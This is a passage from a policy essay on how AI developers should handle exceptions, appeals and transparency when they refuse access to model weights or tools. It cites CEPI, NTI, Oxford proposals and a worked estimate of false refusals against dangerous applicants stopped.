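Some legitimate applicants will fail the checks in any tiered system. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) describes access decisions at frontier AI companies as often ad hoc and opaque. It recommends that companies classify users in advance and commit to when each group will gain or lose access. An exceptions process needs similar commitments, or it will mostly help people who know someone at the company.

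If software rejected the form from the independent researcher who wanted to use SAM 3 to pick out microorganisms in microscope images, a person should read it before the refusal becomes final. One of NTI's interviewees likewise preferred legitimacy checks with a human in the loop to automated checks alone. The gatekeeper should then give a reason specific enough to act on, such as "we could not confirm your affiliation", and say whether the obstacle is security, sanctions law or a commercial restriction, so that the researcher knows whether more evidence could help.

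Next, the researcher should be able to correct and resubmit the form, then appeal to a new reviewer, as in a sponsorship pool. Each stage needs a deadline, because otherwise a gatekeeper can leave requests pending for months instead of refusing them.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has some of these features. Applicants can track their requests online and reapply seven days after a refusal, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic describes no appeal. OpenAI tells organisations that want to question a GPT-Rosalind decision to follow the instructions in their decision notice, or to contact support if those are unclear. Both companies offer refused applicants more recourse than Hugging Face does by default.

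Longpre and colleagues want an appeals process whose criteria and outcomes are visible to the wider community. They designed it for researchers whose accounts a company has suspended, but it would suit refused applicants equally well. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend transparency reports and a research access programme run through an independent intermediary, so that the developer doesn't judge its own critics.

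For weights, a useful report would count applications, approvals, refusals, appeals and reversals by country and type of affiliation, grouping countries that have only a few applicants. The success rate of appeals doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Suppose a gatekeeper refuses 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 60 win, a success rate of 60%. If the appeal decisions are correct, between 6% and 96% of the refusals were wrong, depending on the 900 people who never appealed. The gatekeeper could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of those 900 refusals.

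### Who should judge legitimacy?

A fair process can still produce poor decisions if nobody involved knows the applicant's part of the world. In March 2026, the vaccine funder CEPI and the WHO Regional Office for Africa held a two-day workshop in Nairobi on AI tools for pandemic preparedness, including a platform CEPI is building to speed up vaccine development. CEPI plans tiered access to its data and tools, with stricter verification for the riskier ones.

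Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that workshop participants wanted decisions about trusted users and legitimate institutions to depend on context and be consistent with equitable access. Participants also wanted representative, transparent and trusted governance to oversee those decisions. Sarah Carter also co-wrote NTI's framework, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence. But the workshop was held in an African city, unlike NTI's consultation.

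CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria defined in advance, which may conflict with the request for judgements that depend on context. A gatekeeper could reconcile them by fixing what an applicant must show while varying the evidence it accepts. For example, every applicant might have to show that they do the work they describe, which could be established by a grant in Boston or a call to a head of department in Kumasi. People who know both places would have to decide whether the two are equally convincing. Carter and Olsen report that CEPI's governance is still under development, so it isn't yet clear who those people would be.

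Two papers by researchers at Oxford propose wider changes. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager et al., 2024) assesses options ranging from countries building their own models to structured access to existing ones. It recommends strengthening regional bodies and giving excluded countries a part in governance, together with safety assurances that address the concerns of leading AI countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) also combines the transfer of technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

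The most concrete plan is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025). It proposes shared public AI infrastructure. The first hub would run on India's national supercomputers, host multilingual models, provide computing credits and train developers from partner countries. The paper also suggests licences that widen access to proprietary models, much as patent pools have done for medicines.

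These proposals are mainly about countries, and none directly covers how a reviewer should handle an application from someone without an employer. A regional hub could still help such an applicant if a developer let it host the model's weights in a secure environment. Staff in the region could then check who she was, and she wouldn't need her own hardware. But a hub that admitted only universities and government teams would exclude her, just as Google's form for AlphaFold 3 does.

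### Cost, consistency and dishonest applicants

Exceptions take staff time. NTI's interviewees thought a simple registration would burden users very little, but NTI warns that developers with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain it. The checks at levels 3 and 4 would need continuing support.

Reviewing each applicant once may cost little. Acelas and colleagues estimated 16 minutes and $14 per person for DNA customers. At those rates, reviewing 2,000 unaffiliated applicants would take about 533 hours and cost $28,000, plus the cost of any appeals. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a university laboratory that had released a model might not be able to. The laboratory could save money by sharing low-risk models without review.

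Reviewers will also disagree with each other. A gatekeeper can limit this by writing down its criteria, having two people independently judge a sample of cases, and keeping a record of earlier decisions. Complaints about Llama suggest that automatic checks can be inconsistent too.

The objection about dishonest applicants is more serious, because someone who can't fake an affiliation might invent a convincing story. In the earlier invented example, refusing all 2,000 unaffiliated applicants stops six dangerous people and wrongly refuses 1,994 harmless ones. If reviewers instead approved 80% of the harmless applicants and 20% of the dangerous ones, they would wrongly refuse about 399 people and stop 4.8 dangerous ones on average. That is about 83 false refusals for each dangerous person stopped, down from 332.

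If reviewers can't tell harmless applicants from dangerous ones and approve 80% of both, the ratio stays at 332, as it would if they approved applicants at random. Reviewers therefore need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a call with a former supervisor or a long public record of work. Typing a false affiliation is easier than faking either, so a dishonest applicant may prefer the ordinary route.

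Even good reviewers in this example let in an average of 1.2 more dangerous people than a blanket refusal would. This hardly matters when many similar models are open, but it could be unacceptable for a model that helps people make pathogens. In that case, an exception could grant an account in a secure environment, so that a mistaken approval doesn't put a copy of the weights permanently beyond the gatekeeper's control.
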